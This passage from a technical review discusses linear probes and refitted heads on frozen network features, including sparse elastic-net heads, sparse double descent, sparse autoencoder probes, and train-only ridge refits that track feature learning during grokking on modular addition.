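λ [q(|w₁| + … + |w_M|) + (1 − q)‖w‖²/2]

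Setting q = 1 gives LASSO, and q = 0 gives ridge regression. Every feature was standardised first, so that no neuron was favoured because of its scale.

Their solver starts with a λ just large enough to make every weight zero. It then lowers λ in 100 steps to a thousandth of that value, starting each fit from the previous solution. Neurons enter the head as λ falls, producing a series of heads that ranges from empty to dense. The full series for ImageNet, with about a million images, took roughly six hours on one graphics processor.

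From each series they chose the sparsest head whose validation accuracy was within 5% of the best. For a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, about 20 features per class were enough. The table compares the original dense heads with the sparse ones. It also gives each head's accuracy with only its k largest weights per class, and with only the remaining weights.

| Task | k | Dense head | Dense, top k | Dense, others | Sparse head | Sparse, top k | Sparse, others |
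|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 10 | 74.0% | 58.5% | 55.2% | 72.2% | 69.8% | 10.8% |
| Places-10 (scenes) | 10 | 83.3% | 83.6% | 81.2% | 77.4% | 77.4% | 10.0% |
| Film review sentiment | 5 | 91.5% | 53.1% | 91.3% | 90.4% | 90.4% | 50.9% |
| Toxic comments | 5 | 83.3% | 55.4% | 57.9% | 82.5% | 82.3% | 50.0% |

On ImageNet, removing about 99% of the head's inputs lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. On the sentiment task, the dense head's five largest weights were almost useless by themselves, and removing them did almost no harm, yet five neurons chosen by the elastic net reached 90.4% accuracy. The largest weights in a dense head are therefore a poor guide to which neurons would be enough for the task.

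On Places-10, the dense head's top ten features did better than the sparse head, which lost nearly six points. So a small set of good features existed, and either the elastic net's choice of features or its shrinkage of the weights caused the loss.

Only one sparse head, for detecting insults, beat the dense head, with 77.1% accuracy against 72.7%. So in most cases, the dense head's use of so many neurons did not limit accuracy.

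Sparse heads were also easier for people to understand. In 1,000 tasks, online workers saw visualisations of five features that a head used for some class, along with their weights, but not the name of the class. They then chose which of three images the model would score highest for that class. They were right 63.0% of the time for sparse heads and 35.6% for dense ones, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Part of this gap arises because five features are a much larger share of a sparse head's inputs than of a dense head's.

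A sparse head is a new classifier, so an explanation of its decisions may not apply to the original network. Wong and colleagues checked this with a toxicity classifier that earlier researchers had trained to be less biased against identity groups. The sparse head's features suggested that it treated identity words as evidence against toxicity. Adding the word "christianity" to toxic comments changed the sparse head's prediction to non-toxic in 74.4% of cases and the original dense head's in 62.2%, so the refit had revealed a real fault in the network. The match was weaker when Wong and colleagues used the sparse head's features to choose word substitutions that should reverse a sentiment prediction. These worked on 73.1% of sentences with the sparse head but only 52.2% with the dense one.

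Good accuracy with a few neurons doesn't mean that those neurons are special, either. *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* (2023) reports that many random subsets of a layer's neurons, if large enough, perform about as well as the whole layer on various tasks. In one adversarially trained ResNet-50, a random 10% of the neurons had a similarity of over 90% with the full layer. The elastic net's 20 features for each class are only 1% of such a layer, so its selection still helps, but other selections might do equally well. The ImageNet network may also still need the full layer, because with 1,000 classes and 20 features for each, the average neuron appears in about ten class scores.

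### L1 training and sparse double descent

In *Sparse Double Descent*, He, Xie and colleagues (2022) found that making a network sparser reduced overfitting only at high sparsity. We might expect it to do so at lower sparsity too, if fewer neurons mean less capacity to memorise. They trained networks on images with some labels deliberately made wrong, then repeatedly removed 20% of the remaining weights and retrained. As sparsity increased, test accuracy first fell, then rose, and finally collapsed.

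The first fall in test accuracy came near the interpolation threshold, where the network could barely fit all the noisy labels. At higher sparsity it could no longer memorise them, and test accuracy improved. He et al. saw this pattern in several architectures and datasets, using five random seeds on MNIST and three on the other datasets, and even when they removed weights at random. They also checked that the networks had finished training at every level of sparsity.

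In *Manipulating Sparse Double Descent*, Zhang (2024) looked for the same effect with an L1 penalty during training. The networks had one hidden layer of 5, 10, 25, 50, 75 or 100 ReLU neurons and learned to classify MNIST digits. Zhang describes the hidden layer as a learned approximation of a kernel and the final layer as a linear classifier on it. He reports a form of sparse double descent at every width, with more rises and falls in the narrower networks, and suggests that the effect does not depend on width.

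This evidence is much weaker than that of He and colleagues. Zhang presents the results only as plotted curves and does not report the number of runs or how many weights ended up at zero. The last omission matters because Zhang trained with stochastic gradient descent, which usually leaves weights fluctuating around zero unless the procedure sets small ones to zero. The paper does not mention label noise, which was central to the earlier experiments.

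A rise and fall in test error as the penalty changes need not come from sparsity. *Regularization-wise double descent* (2022) reports the same shape for an L2 penalty, which sets no weights to zero, in a convolutional network trained with 20% label noise. It also derives the effect for ridge regression. When features have different scales, each scale has its own trade-off between bias and variance, and the sum of these trade-off curves can have two minima. Repeating Zhang's experiment with an L2 penalty would show whether the L1 penalty has any effect that the L2 penalty doesn't.

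Extra weight decay also removed the effect for a small fully connected network on MNIST, but not for a ResNet-18 on the CIFAR datasets (*The Quest of Finding the Antidote to Sparse Double Descent*, 2023).

*Minimum ℓ1-norm interpolators* (2021) offers another possible explanation for the many rises and falls. Among the linear models that fit all the training labels exactly, the one with the smallest L1 norm can have a test error that rises and falls several times as the number of features grows. However, this happens when there are more features than examples, whereas Zhang's largest network gives its final layer only 100 features for MNIST's 60,000 training images.

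L1 training also imposes a different penalty from a LASSO refit. If the penalty on a neuron is |a| plus the sum of its absolute incoming weights, then for a fixed product of the two terms, the smallest total is twice the square root of that product. *Nonconvex regularization for sparse neural networks* (2020) proves the general version of this result. Four neurons with contributions of size 1 incur the same LASSO penalty as one neuron with a contribution of size 4, but twice the square-root penalty, so L1 training more strongly favours a few large neurons. It also removes individual incoming connections from neurons that stay active, as *Topology and Geometry of the Learning Space of ReLU Networks* (2026) shows. A change in test error after L1 training could therefore come from the features or from the final layer.

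Ridge and LASSO refits on the same frozen features would separate these causes, but Zhang proposes them only as future work, using pretrained vision models fine-tuned on MNIST. No one appears to have published that experiment. It would need fewer training images than features to be informative about double descent. With all 60,000 images and a layer of 2,048 features, both penalties could be very small, and the ridge and LASSO heads would be almost the same.

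The closest published work is *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026). It fits logistic regressions with L1 and L2 penalties to the same 9,216 neurons of a frozen language model to distinguish human-written from machine-written text. But it uses the L1 fit to select neurons and the L2 fit to measure the effect of altering them, so it does not compare how well the two heads generalise.

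### Sparse probes on a new set of features

The rotation example suggests that LASSO might work better if we first changed the features so that each concept had its own feature. Sparse autoencoders are meant to do this for language models. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a much longer list of numbers, called latents, of which only a few are nonzero for any input. Many latents respond to something recognisable, such as a topic or a phrase.

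In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether such latents make better probes. They collected 113 binary classification tasks, ranging from grammaticality to whether a headline appeared on the front page. For each task, they took the activations of Gemma-2-9B, an open language model, at the last token of the text. They kept the 16 or 128 latents whose averages differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression with an L1 penalty to them. They compared this with five ordinary methods applied to the raw activations, including logistic regression with an L2 penalty.

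To avoid choosing a winner after seeing the test results, they imagined a practitioner who tries every available method and keeps the one with the best validation score. They then measured how much adding sparse autoencoder probes to the available methods changed the practitioner's test score. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose these probes for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly.

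Sparsity should help more in other settings, so they also reduced the training set to as few as two examples and varied the balance between the classes. Adding the new probes gave no meaningful improvement at any setting. Validation scores were unreliable when up to half of the training labels were wrong, or when the test texts differed systematically from the training texts. In those cases they compared one sparse autoencoder probe directly with logistic regression, and again found no advantage.

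A recognisable latent may still be a poor feature. In detecting the phrase "living room", a single latent scored 0.99 on English text, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. It scored 0.64 on texts translated into French, because it responded to the English words rather than their meaning.

Earlier work at Anthropic had reported a small advantage for sparse autoencoder probes. Kantamneni and colleagues came closer to this result when they took each latent's maximum over all tokens in the text. The probes then outperformed the baseline on 19.6% of 60 tasks, up from 2.2% with the last token only. But the figure fell to 8.7% when the comparison included a raw-activation probe that also used every token, so much of the apparent advantage had come from a weak baseline.

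The study changes both the features and the penalty, and it discards most latents before the L1 fit, so we can't tell which of these choices is responsible for the result. Still, the result is strong evidence against a general benefit from the whole procedure. It is compatible with the theory of sparse targets, because that theory assumes that all input directions are equally likely. Real activations vary far more in some directions than in others, and ridge regression needs few examples if the concept lies along directions with large variance. Probes with 128 latents also did better than probes with 16, so the information was not confined to a handful of latents. Kantamneni and colleagues add that current autoencoders reconstruct activations imperfectly, and that even a model's true features might give a probe only a mild advantage.

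Changing the features can change how concentrated the information is without changing how much there is. In *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026), linear probes on three versions of a sparse autoencoder for images all reached about 82% ImageNet accuracy when they could use enough units. The versions differed only in how many units a probe needed to reach that accuracy.

### Unstable selection among correlated neurons

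When two neurons carry nearly the same information, LASSO's choice between them can be arbitrary. Suppose two neurons are identical, both with a value of 1 on a single training example with label 2. With λ = 1, their weights in a LASSO solution add up to 1, but every split into two nonnegative weights has the same penalty. A ridge penalty favors equal weights, because they have the smallest sum of squares for a given total. The elastic net includes a ridge penalty and so also favors equal weights, which Wong and colleagues give as one reason for using it.

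The preference may be too weak to help if the neurons are similar but not identical. For example, two standardised neurons might have a correlation of 0.98 with each other, and correlations of 0.50 and 0.495 with the standardised label. With an L1 strength of 0.4, LASSO selects only the first. In another sample, chance could easily reverse the order, and LASSO would then select only the second. With the same L1 strength, the elastic net includes both neurons if q is below about 0.93, but Wong and colleagues set q to 0.99 in their timing experiments, which would still leave one out.

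Repeating the selection on different data shows which choices are stable. The BERT study ran its L1 selection in 15 separate fits and kept the neurons that appeared in at least 80% of them. It also chose the penalty and the sample size to make the selections agree as much as possible, while requiring each selection to include at least 50 neurons. However, this rule can reject useful neurons. If every fit selects one of two interchangeable neurons, each might appear in only about half of the fits, and the rule would reject both. The predictions would hardly differ between fits, so the classifier can be stable even when the selected neurons change.

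LASSO's second drawback, which is easier to correct, is that the same λ determines both how many neurons remain and how much their weights shrink. In the unrotated two-point example, LASSO keeps the first neuron but predicts 1 for a training example whose label is 2. A common remedy is to use LASSO only to choose the neurons, then fit a ridge head to them with a separate penalty. With a ridge penalty of 0.1, the prediction for that example rises to 1.82.

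The second fit is kernel regression again, with a kernel that includes only the selected neurons. But LASSO used the labels to select them, so methods such as generalised cross-validation, which assume fixed features, can greatly underestimate test error. If a layer had 2,048 neurons, none of them related to the label, the strongest correlation between a neuron and the label in 100 examples would still be about 0.35 by chance, and a ridge fit to the same examples would include this chance correlation in its predictions. Using separate examples for the selection and the ridge fit avoids this error, but it leaves less data for each step and makes LASSO's choice among correlated neurons even less stable.

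## Ridge refits during delayed generalisation on modular addition

In modular addition, the input is a pair of whole numbers (a, b), each from 0 to p − 1, and the answer is the remainder when a + b is divided by the prime p. With p = 31, the answer for (17, 20) is 6. Only p² pairs exist, so researchers can train a network on some of them and test it on all the rest. They also know what useful features look like, because the answer depends only on the sum.

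In 2022, Power and colleagues reported that networks trained on small tasks of this kind can fit all their training examples long before they generalise, a delay now known as grokking. Training accuracy stays at 100% throughout the delay, so it can't show whether the network is getting closer to a general solution. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan looked for such progress by refitting the final layer at regular intervals, using only the training pairs.

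### The refit and the Fourier fraction

The main experiment used a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. The input has 2p entries, all zero except for a 1 marking the value of a and another marking the value of b. Each neuron therefore has one weight uₐ for each possible value of a and one weight v_b for each possible value of b, and its activation is max(0, uₐ + v_b).

Let Φₜ contain the features of the n training pairs after t updates. The refit is the matrix B that minimises

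‖T − ΦₜB‖² + λ‖B‖², with λ = 0.001n

Each row of T is the target for one pair, with 1 − 1/p for the correct answer and −1/p for every other answer. The refit's answer to a new pair is the number with the highest score.

The Fourier fraction measures how much the features depend on the remainder of a + b after division by p. Each neuron has p average activations, one for each remainder, taken over all pairs with that remainder. The fraction is the variance of each neuron's p averages, summed over neurons, divided by the neurons' total variance over all p² pairs. It is 1 if every neuron depends only on the remainder, and 0 if each neuron's averages are all equal. It is called the Fourier fraction because any function of the remainder is a constant plus a combination of the waves cos(2πk(a + b)/p) and sin(2πk(a + b)/p), with frequencies k from 1 to (p − 1)/2.

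Even an excellent network can have a Fourier fraction far below 1. Suppose a neuron squares the sum of two waves, cos θa + cos θb, where θ = 2πk/p. Its activation is

1 + ½ cos 2θa + ½ cos 2θb + cos θ(a + b) + cos θ(a − b)

The four waves have variances of 1/8, 1/8, 1/2 and 1/2, so the wave that depends on a + b accounts for 0.4 of the total variance. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan point out that the maximum-margin network with squared activations also has a Fourier fraction of 0.4.

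### The main experiment

They first searched for settings that would produce the effect. A search of 96 runs at p = 17 found none. After a second search of 48 runs at p = 23 and p = 31, they chose p = 31, 512 neurons and a random 80% of the pairs for training, which gives 768 training pairs and 193 held-out ones. They fixed these settings and a window from update 4,500 to update 12,000 before drawing 20 new combinations of starting weights and training pairs. Because the search used held-out accuracy, the 20 runs test whether the effect recurs under settings selected for it, not how common it is.

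| | Update 4,500 | Update 12,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Network's held-out accuracy | 0% | 91.7–98.4% |
| Fourier fraction | 0.018–0.020 | 0.115–0.116 |
| Norm of the hidden weights | 128.9–130.5 | 57.4–57.7 |

In every run, the refit first showed 90% held-out accuracy at update 6,500, while the network first reached 90% between updates 9,631 and 11,665. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan computed the refit only every 500 updates, so it may have crossed 90% slightly earlier. At update 6,000, the refit was above 70% and the network was at 5.7% or less.

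Throughout the window, every network classified all its training pairs correctly, and its training loss varied by only 6.3% to 7.8%. The loss was about 1.5, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.22 for the correct answer. That is enough for a correct classification if none of the other 30 answers has a higher probability. The nearly constant loss means that the network's average confidence on the training pairs barely changed, but its features and its answers to other pairs could still change.

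The loss fell by 1.5% to 3.4% as the network's held-out accuracy rose from 10% to 90%. To find out whether the network could recover without any such fall, the researchers registered a further test at p = 23 that required 18 of 20 new runs to succeed, but only 10 did. In a second registered test, which followed the recovery only up to 50% accuracy, all 20 runs succeeded.

### Why the network is later than the refit

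The norm of the head suggests an explanation other than the head taking more than 3,000 updates to catch up with the network's features. Each update multiplies the head by 0.994 and adds a step of length 0.03 along the negative gradient, so the influence of any one step halves about every 115 updates, and the norm cannot settle above 0.03/0.006 = 5. It can come close to 5 only if recent steps all point in nearly the same direction.

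During the window the head's norm stayed between 4.997 and 5.000, so the head must have been almost parallel to the recent negative gradients. For a convex loss such as cross-entropy, a head exactly parallel to its negative gradient has the lowest loss of any head with the same or a smaller norm. The network's head was therefore probably close to optimal for its loss and norm limit throughout the window, and slow optimisation is unlikely to explain the delay. The refit uses the same features and training pairs but a different loss and penalty. A refit with cross-entropy and a norm limit of 5 would probably have generalised about as late as the network.

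The penalty also became stronger relative to the features. Their total variance fell to about a fifth of its initial value over the window, so a fixed λ had roughly the effect of a λ five times as large. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan acknowledge that the result therefore does not separate changes in the features' direction from changes in their scale.

The sixfold rise in the Fourier fraction also came mainly from the loss of other variation. The variance that depends on the sum grew by only 22% to 31%, while the total variance shrank by about 80%.

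### Two theorems with constructed starting points

Kumar and Sankaranarayanan also prove, in two theorems, that a network can fit its training data, keep a nearly constant loss and then generalise. Both theorems begin with a specially constructed network, and neither shows that ordinary training would reach such a state.

In the first theorem, the training set contains the pairs where b − a is a nonzero square modulo p, just under half of all pairs. The network needs at least p(p² + 3)/2 neurons, or 515,302 for p = 101, the smallest prime that the theorem covers. One group of neurons classifies all training pairs correctly by a small margin. A second group is active only on held-out pairs, where it initially causes wrong answers. A third group has no connection to the output and no variance that depends on the sum.

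Weight decay shrinks the second and third groups while the first maintains the training predictions. The network's held-out accuracy rises from 0 to 100%, and the Fourier fraction rises by more than 0.0998. The training loss stays within 0.0201 of log p, the loss of a network that gives every answer the same probability. The refit's held-out accuracy also starts at zero, and for p of at least 1,764 it later reaches at least (p − 1)/(p + 1). The theorem does not establish whether the refit's accuracy or the network's rises first.

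The second theorem does establish that the refit generalises before the network. Each pair enters the training set with probability 4/5, and the training loss stays within about 5% of a chosen level, which can be arbitrarily close to zero. The refit's held-out accuracy is zero at the start and close to 100% from the first update onwards. The network's held-out accuracy stays near zero until a chosen later update, when it also becomes close to 100%. The Fourier fraction increases at every step but remains of order 1/p. The construction needs p²(p − 1)² neurons, or about 102 million for p = 101, and the proof works only for primes above an unspecified threshold.

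In this second construction, the initial features already span every function on the p² pairs, so a linear head that is correct on every pair exists before training begins. The refit improves during training because the ridge penalty selects a better head from the many that fit the training pairs.

A case with two features shows how this can happen so suddenly. Suppose a training example has features (s, m) and label 1, and a new input, also with label 1, has features (s, −m). With almost no penalty, the ridge head is (s, m)/(s² + m²), and its prediction for the new input is

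(s² − m²)/(s² + m²)

If m = 1 and s = 0.9, the prediction is about −0.10, which has the wrong sign. If s grows to 1.1, the prediction becomes about 0.10, which has the right sign. The two features span the same space in both cases, but the larger s reduces the ridge penalty for relying on the feature that generalises.

### Transformers, where the plain refit comes last

In transformers, the order was reversed. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan trained ten one-block transformers at p = 89, ten at p = 113 and ten two-block transformers at p = 113, and applied the same ridge refit to the 128 numbers that enter each transformer's head. In all 30 runs, the refit reached 50% held-out accuracy later than the network did. The median delay was 700, 1,200 and 500 updates in the three groups, respectively. Feature scale cannot explain this delay, because these transformers normalise the 128 numbers to a constant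 length.

Their explanation starts with the refit's targets, each an equal-weight sum of waves of every frequency. Ridge regression is linear in its targets, so its scores are an equal-weight sum of separate fits, one for each frequency. There are 56 frequencies at p = 113, but when a one-block transformer reached 50% accuracy, its features could predict only 7 to 13 of them on held-out pairs.

The fits for frequencies outside the strongest eight mostly added errors. In repeats of two runs, one with a single block and one with two blocks, these fits explained 38% and 53% of the target variance on training pairs. On held-out pairs, they did worse than predicting the average, with R² values of −0.42 and −0.49.

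Kumar and Sankaranarayanan therefore tried a filtered refit that keeps only the eight frequencies with the most energy in the features, measured on the training pairs alone. They also applied this filter to the network's own scores without refitting, and separately fitted a logistic head, which uses cross-entropy as the network does. The table shows how many updates before the network each method reached 50% accuracy in one-block transformers. Negative numbers mean the method got there later. The values are medians over ten runs and exclude held-out pairs (a, b) whose mirror image (b, a) was in the training set, since the network could answer those from memory.

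| Method | p = 61 | p = 89 | p = 113 | p = 149 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge refit, all frequencies | −680 | −780 | −1,310 | −1,510 |
| Ridge refit, eight frequencies | 800 | 560 | 860 | 1,180 |
| Network's own scores, eight frequencies | 760 | 520 | 810 | 1,060 |
| Logistic refit | 20 | 20 | 30 | 60 |

Filtering the network's own scores gave almost the same lead as the filtered refit, so the network's head was already using the frequencies that generalise, but memorised terms at other frequencies obscured them. The logistic refit reached 50% at almost the same time as the network, so the head was doing nearly as well as its own type of loss allowed. This supports the explanation above for the one-hidden-layer networks, although Kumar and Sankaranarayanan fitted logistic heads only to the transformers.

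Eight frequencies are not always enough. At p = 61, the filtered refit levelled off at about 96% and reached 90% after the network did. With 16 frequencies, the refit reached both 50% and 90% before the network in 49 of 50 runs, but that number was chosen after the results for p = 61 were known.

The filter had the opposite effect on one-hidden-layer networks, where every frequency becomes useful before the network generalises. In repeats of single runs, it reduced the refit's lead in reaching 50% accuracy from 2,800 updates to 2,400 at p = 31, and from 1,400 to 700 at p = 101. An experimenter who didn't know which frequencies a network uses could therefore draw the wrong conclusion from the refit, with or without the filter.

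### Other primes and settings

Many of the other experiments did not show both a flat loss and delayed generalisation. For one-hidden-layer networks at several primes, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan required at least three quarters of the rise in held-out accuracy to occur with the loss within about 3% of its peak. The network also had to keep classifying the training pairs correctly during that period, the Fourier fraction had to rise by at least 0.02, and the final held-out accuracy had to reach 99%. Of ten runs per prime, nine met these conditions at p = 23, four at p = 31 and none at p = 47, 61 or 101.

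Deeper networks at p = 31 did better, meeting the conditions in 40, 39 and 38 of 40 runs with three, four and five hidden layers respectively, after a preliminary run had set the learning rate of the last hidden layer. The same recipe failed in all 20 runs at p = 23 and in all four runs with wider layers. It also failed in all 20 runs where a normalised ordinary gradient replaced the hidden-layer update that gives every singular direction of the gradient equal weight. Those 20 networks still generalised, but their loss fell as they did so.

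The refit usually improved before the network did, even when the loss was not flat. In 160 retuned runs with three or four hidden layers at p = 47 and p = 61, the refit typically reached 50% accuracy before the network did in all 16 combinations of depth, prime and training-set size, with median leads of 1,200 to 9,500 updates. Only 9 of these runs met the flat-loss conditions. When training used half of all pairs, the loss more than doubled between the refit's early rise in accuracy and the network's recovery.

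A stricter test on the 120 deeper networks at p = 31 did not settle whether the refit or the network improved first. It used a refit whose penalty scaled with the variance of the features. To pass, a run had to meet several conditions, including that the refit rose from at most 70% to 90% near the peak of the loss, before the network did. No run passed, although 49 met all the conditions that did not involve the refit. This does not show that the network improved first, because a run would also fail if the refit was already above 70% at the start of that period.

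### How a fitted head can still improve the features

If the head has already fitted the training pairs, it is not obvious what drives the features to keep improving. Tian (2025), in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, gives an answer for two-layer networks trained with squared error and weight decay. Let Y contain the labels and V the network's head, with features and labels centred. Gradient descent moves the features along

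G = (Y − ΦV)Vᵀ

which is the residual multiplied by the head. At the start of training the head is random, so G is mostly noise. The head then learns much faster than the features and approaches the ridge solution, where

G = λ(K + λI)⁻¹ YYᵀ Φ(ΦᵀΦ + λI)⁻¹

If λ = 0 and the features can fit the labels exactly, the residual and G are both zero. With weight decay, the head leaves part of the labels unfitted, and this residual keeps changing the features.

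In the two-point example from the first section, Φ is the identity matrix and y = (2, 1), so, ignoring the centring, G = λyyᵀ/(1 + λ)². With λ = 1, the first point's features move along (1, 0.5) and the second's along (0.5, 0.25). Both move in the same direction, by amounts proportional to their labels, which aligns the kernel with the labels. With λ = 0.001, the movement is about 250 times smaller. It is also small when λ is very large, because the head is then close to zero.

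For a wide layer of random neurons, Tian shows that G is approximately proportional to λYYᵀΦ. Each neuron becomes more active on pairs whose answer it already responds to more strongly, and less active on the others. This is gradient ascent on an energy equal to half the squared length of Yᵀφⱼ, where φⱼ lists neuron j's centred activations on the training pairs. If the training set contains all p² pairs, this energy is proportional to the neuron's contribution to the numerator of the Fourier fraction. Tian proves that, for squared activations and an odd modulus, the energy's local maxima are single-frequency waves. A random sample of about p log p of the p² pairs is enough to preserve these maxima.

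Tian's experiment used a modulus of 71, 2,048 hidden neurons and 40% of the pairs for training. In results averaged over 15 random seeds, the networks grokked with a weight decay of 0.0002 but not without it. The head changed most at first, and then the hidden weights did. The theory predicts that later, as the neurons begin to interact, G will favour frequencies the network has not yet learned. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) also describes three stages, driven by competition between reducing the loss and weight decay, and notes their similarity to Tian's.

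Kumar and Sankaranarayanan used cross-entropy and fixed-length updates, so Tian's formula does not describe their networks exactly. But G is still the residual multiplied by the head, and the residual for the correct answer is 1 minus its probability. That probability was typically about 0.22, so the residual stayed large throughout their window. Weight decay helped keep it large by limiting the head's norm to 5, which kept the network's confidence low.

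One of their control experiments also suggests that the head has to learn before the features can improve much. In two runs at p = 101 with an almost frozen head, the refit's held-out accuracy was still below 1% after 40,000 updates, and the Fourier fraction had risen by only 0.002.

Tian stresses that weight decay is sufficient for this mechanism but not necessary. The features also receive a useful gradient before the head has finished fitting the labels, so a large learning rate or slow fitting can have the same effect. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) presents a model in which delayed generalisation can persist without weight decay. For modular addition, however, *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) identifies weight decay as a threshold for forming Fourier structure.

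Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, extend the argument to the NTK. For bias-free ReLU networks with D layers of weights, weight decay again leads to ridge regression with the NTK and a penalty of Dλ, as long as the kernel is nearly constant. The fraction of the target left unfitted along an eigenvector with eigenvalue Λ is then

Dλ/(Λ + Dλ)

This fraction is largest along directions that the current features represent poorly. Pracher and colleagues show how the remaining error can strengthen the kernel along directions useful for the task, but they assume, without deriving it, that correcting the output along such a direction also increases the kernel there.

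In their experiments on modular addition, the time to generalise was inversely proportional to the product of the learning rate and the weight decay, as their theory predicts. But this timing is weak evidence for feature learning, because Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, derives the same relationship for linear models, whose features never change. In those models, weight decay slowly removes a part of the head that affects held-out predictions but not training predictions.

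A train-only refit can distinguish the two cases. If the features are fixed, a refit with a constant λ gives the same held-out accuracy at every checkpoint. In Kumar and Sankaranarayanan's main experiment, this accuracy rose from below 10% to above 90%, so the features must have changed in direction, scale or both.

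## Refits that expose worsening features: small-sample MNIST and noisy labels

Kumar and Sankaranarayanan's refits improved as the networks trained on modular addition, but refits can also get worse during training. In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues describe a network that was trained on 1,000 handwritten digits and whose features seem to deteriorate before it generalises. They describe a similar problem in an image classifier trained on partly wrong labels. They also use measurements of frozen features to test a leading explanation of grokking.

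### The lazy-to-rich account of grokking

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, proposed that a network groks when it first fits its training data lazily, with almost no change in its features, and learns useful features only later. Theorists call training with feature learning "rich", hence the name of the account. Their main example is a network with N neurons and D-dimensional Gaussian inputs:

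f(x) = (α/N) [h(w₁·x) + … + h(w_N·x)], where h(z) = z + εz²/2

The target is ½(β·x)² for an unknown vector β, and ε controls how well the initial NTK suits the target. This kernel has an eigenvalue of 1/D for linear functions but only 2ε²/D² for nearly all quadratic ones, so regression with the kernel needs about D² examples to learn the target. A network that turns its weights towards β needs far fewer. With an intermediate number of examples, the network first fits the training data largely with linear functions, which raises the test error. Later its weights align with β and the test error falls. In one set of runs, the network failed to generalise with 50 examples, grokked with 120 and generalised without delay with 500.

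The output scale α controls how long the network stays lazy. If α is 100, the output before scaling has to change only a hundredth as much to fit the same labels, so the weights and features barely move. Increasing α lengthened the delay before the network generalized, and a small enough α removed the delay. The network grokked without weight decay and while the norm of its weights was growing, so shrinking weights cannot be the general cause of grokking. Changing α also eliminated grokking in a network trained on MNIST and in a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition.

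In the main example, all the output weights are fixed at 1, so the head never trains. The network memorises by making small, coordinated changes to its first-layer weights. Lazy training therefore doesn't require the head to do the fitting, although Chou and colleagues describe lazy training as fitting by the head.

### Measuring the features and the head

Chou and colleagues use three main measures at each checkpoint. One is the probe gap, which is the accuracy of a new linear head on the frozen features minus the accuracy of the network. They fit this head, or probe, only to the network's training examples (a train-only refit), using cross-entropy and 200 steps of AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the gradient.

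The probe uses a strong weight decay of 1 so that high accuracy would reflect well-structured features and not memorisation. However, AdamW normally multiplies weight decay by the learning rate, here 0.001, so the decay shrinks the head by only 0.1% per step and about 18% over all 200 steps. Most of the regularisation probably comes from stopping early. The probe may also be far from its optimum, as one of Moreau and Audiffren's heads was after 200 gradient steps.

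The critical dimension measures how easily a linear classifier can separate the classes, and lower values mean easier separation. It is roughly the smallest number of dimensions to which one can randomly project the features and still have at least an even chance of separating two classes perfectly. The calculation uses up to 30 examples from each class, and two classes of 30 examples with no structure would have a critical dimension of about 30.

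A refit searches for the best direction in feature space, whereas the critical dimension depends on typical directions. Suppose two classes have means of +2 and −2 along one axis, with a standard deviation of 1. The best linear classifier is 97.7% accurate, regardless of how widely both classes spread along a second axis. After projection onto a line at 45 degrees, the best accuracy is 97.5% if the standard deviation along the second axis is 0.2, but only 65% if it is 5. The critical dimension can therefore rise while the best head's accuracy stays the same. Like a ridge refit, the critical dimension depends only on the last-layer kernel, but unlike the refit, it doesn't depend on the overall scale of the features.

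Their third measure is the last-layer kernel's alignment with the labels, calculated in the same way as Canatar and Pehlevan's. They show that the alignment is related to how fast a new head would learn. If the head starts at zero and follows the gradient of half the mean squared error, the loss initially falls at the rate

yᵀKy/n²

for centred features and labels. Ignoring the centring, this rate is 1.25 for the two-point example from the first section. It doubles to 2.5 if we replace the two features with the single label-shaped feature of the same total size. The alignment itself rises from 0.71 to 1.

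They look for four warning signs in these measures:

- The gap between training and test accuracy is much larger for the network than for the probe, which suggests that the network's head has overfitted.
- Probe accuracy falls while the critical dimension rises, which suggests that the features are getting worse.
- The probe is much more accurate than the network, which suggests that the head makes poor use of the features.
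- The kernel aligns better with a misleading signal than with the true labels.

### Feature learning before generalisation

To test the lazy-to-rich account, Chou and colleagues trained fully connected networks and transformers on three tasks: addition modulo 113, composing two permutations of five objects, and sparse parity, which requires multiplying three unknown entries from a list of 40 values of +1 or −1. They trained each network with three random seeds, although the sparse-parity transformer clearly grokked with only one of them.

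The critical dimension fell gradually. It should have stayed level and then dropped if the features hardly changed until the network began to generalise. Roughly 20–80% of its total fall on training data, and 5–50% on test data, came before generalisation began. This starting point was set early, when test accuracy first passed 5% of its eventual maximum, or 60% in the parity task, where guessing gives 50%.

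This refutes a strict reading of the lazy-to-rich account, in which feature learning starts only when generalisation does. A looser reading, in which the features change slowly at first and much faster later, could still be right. At the lower end of the range, 95% of the improvement on test data came after generalisation began. The early fall on training data is weaker evidence, because memorising the labels can also separate the training classes.

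Kumar and colleagues allow for exceptions to the strict pattern. In an appendix, they show a transformer that leaves the lazy regime early and still groks, and they conclude that the lazy-to-rich transition is sufficient but not necessary for grokking. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) likewise treats useful features as already present once the network has memorised its training data, and describes this as compatible with Kumar and colleagues' account.

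*Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias* (Singh, Misra and Orvieto, 2026) provides more evidence of continuous feature learning. In one-layer transformers trained on modular addition, the effective rank and eigenvalues of the features' correlation matrix changed throughout training. Singh and colleagues also question the use of α to control laziness. Kumar and colleagues divide the learning rate by α² to keep early changes in the output comparable, which is appropriate for squared error and plain gradient descent. But AdamW already cancels most of the change in gradient size, so the division alters both the real step size and the weight decay. When Singh and colleagues kept the learning rate fixed, the trend reversed and transformers with a larger α generalised sooner.

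### Whether the head is biased towards the training data

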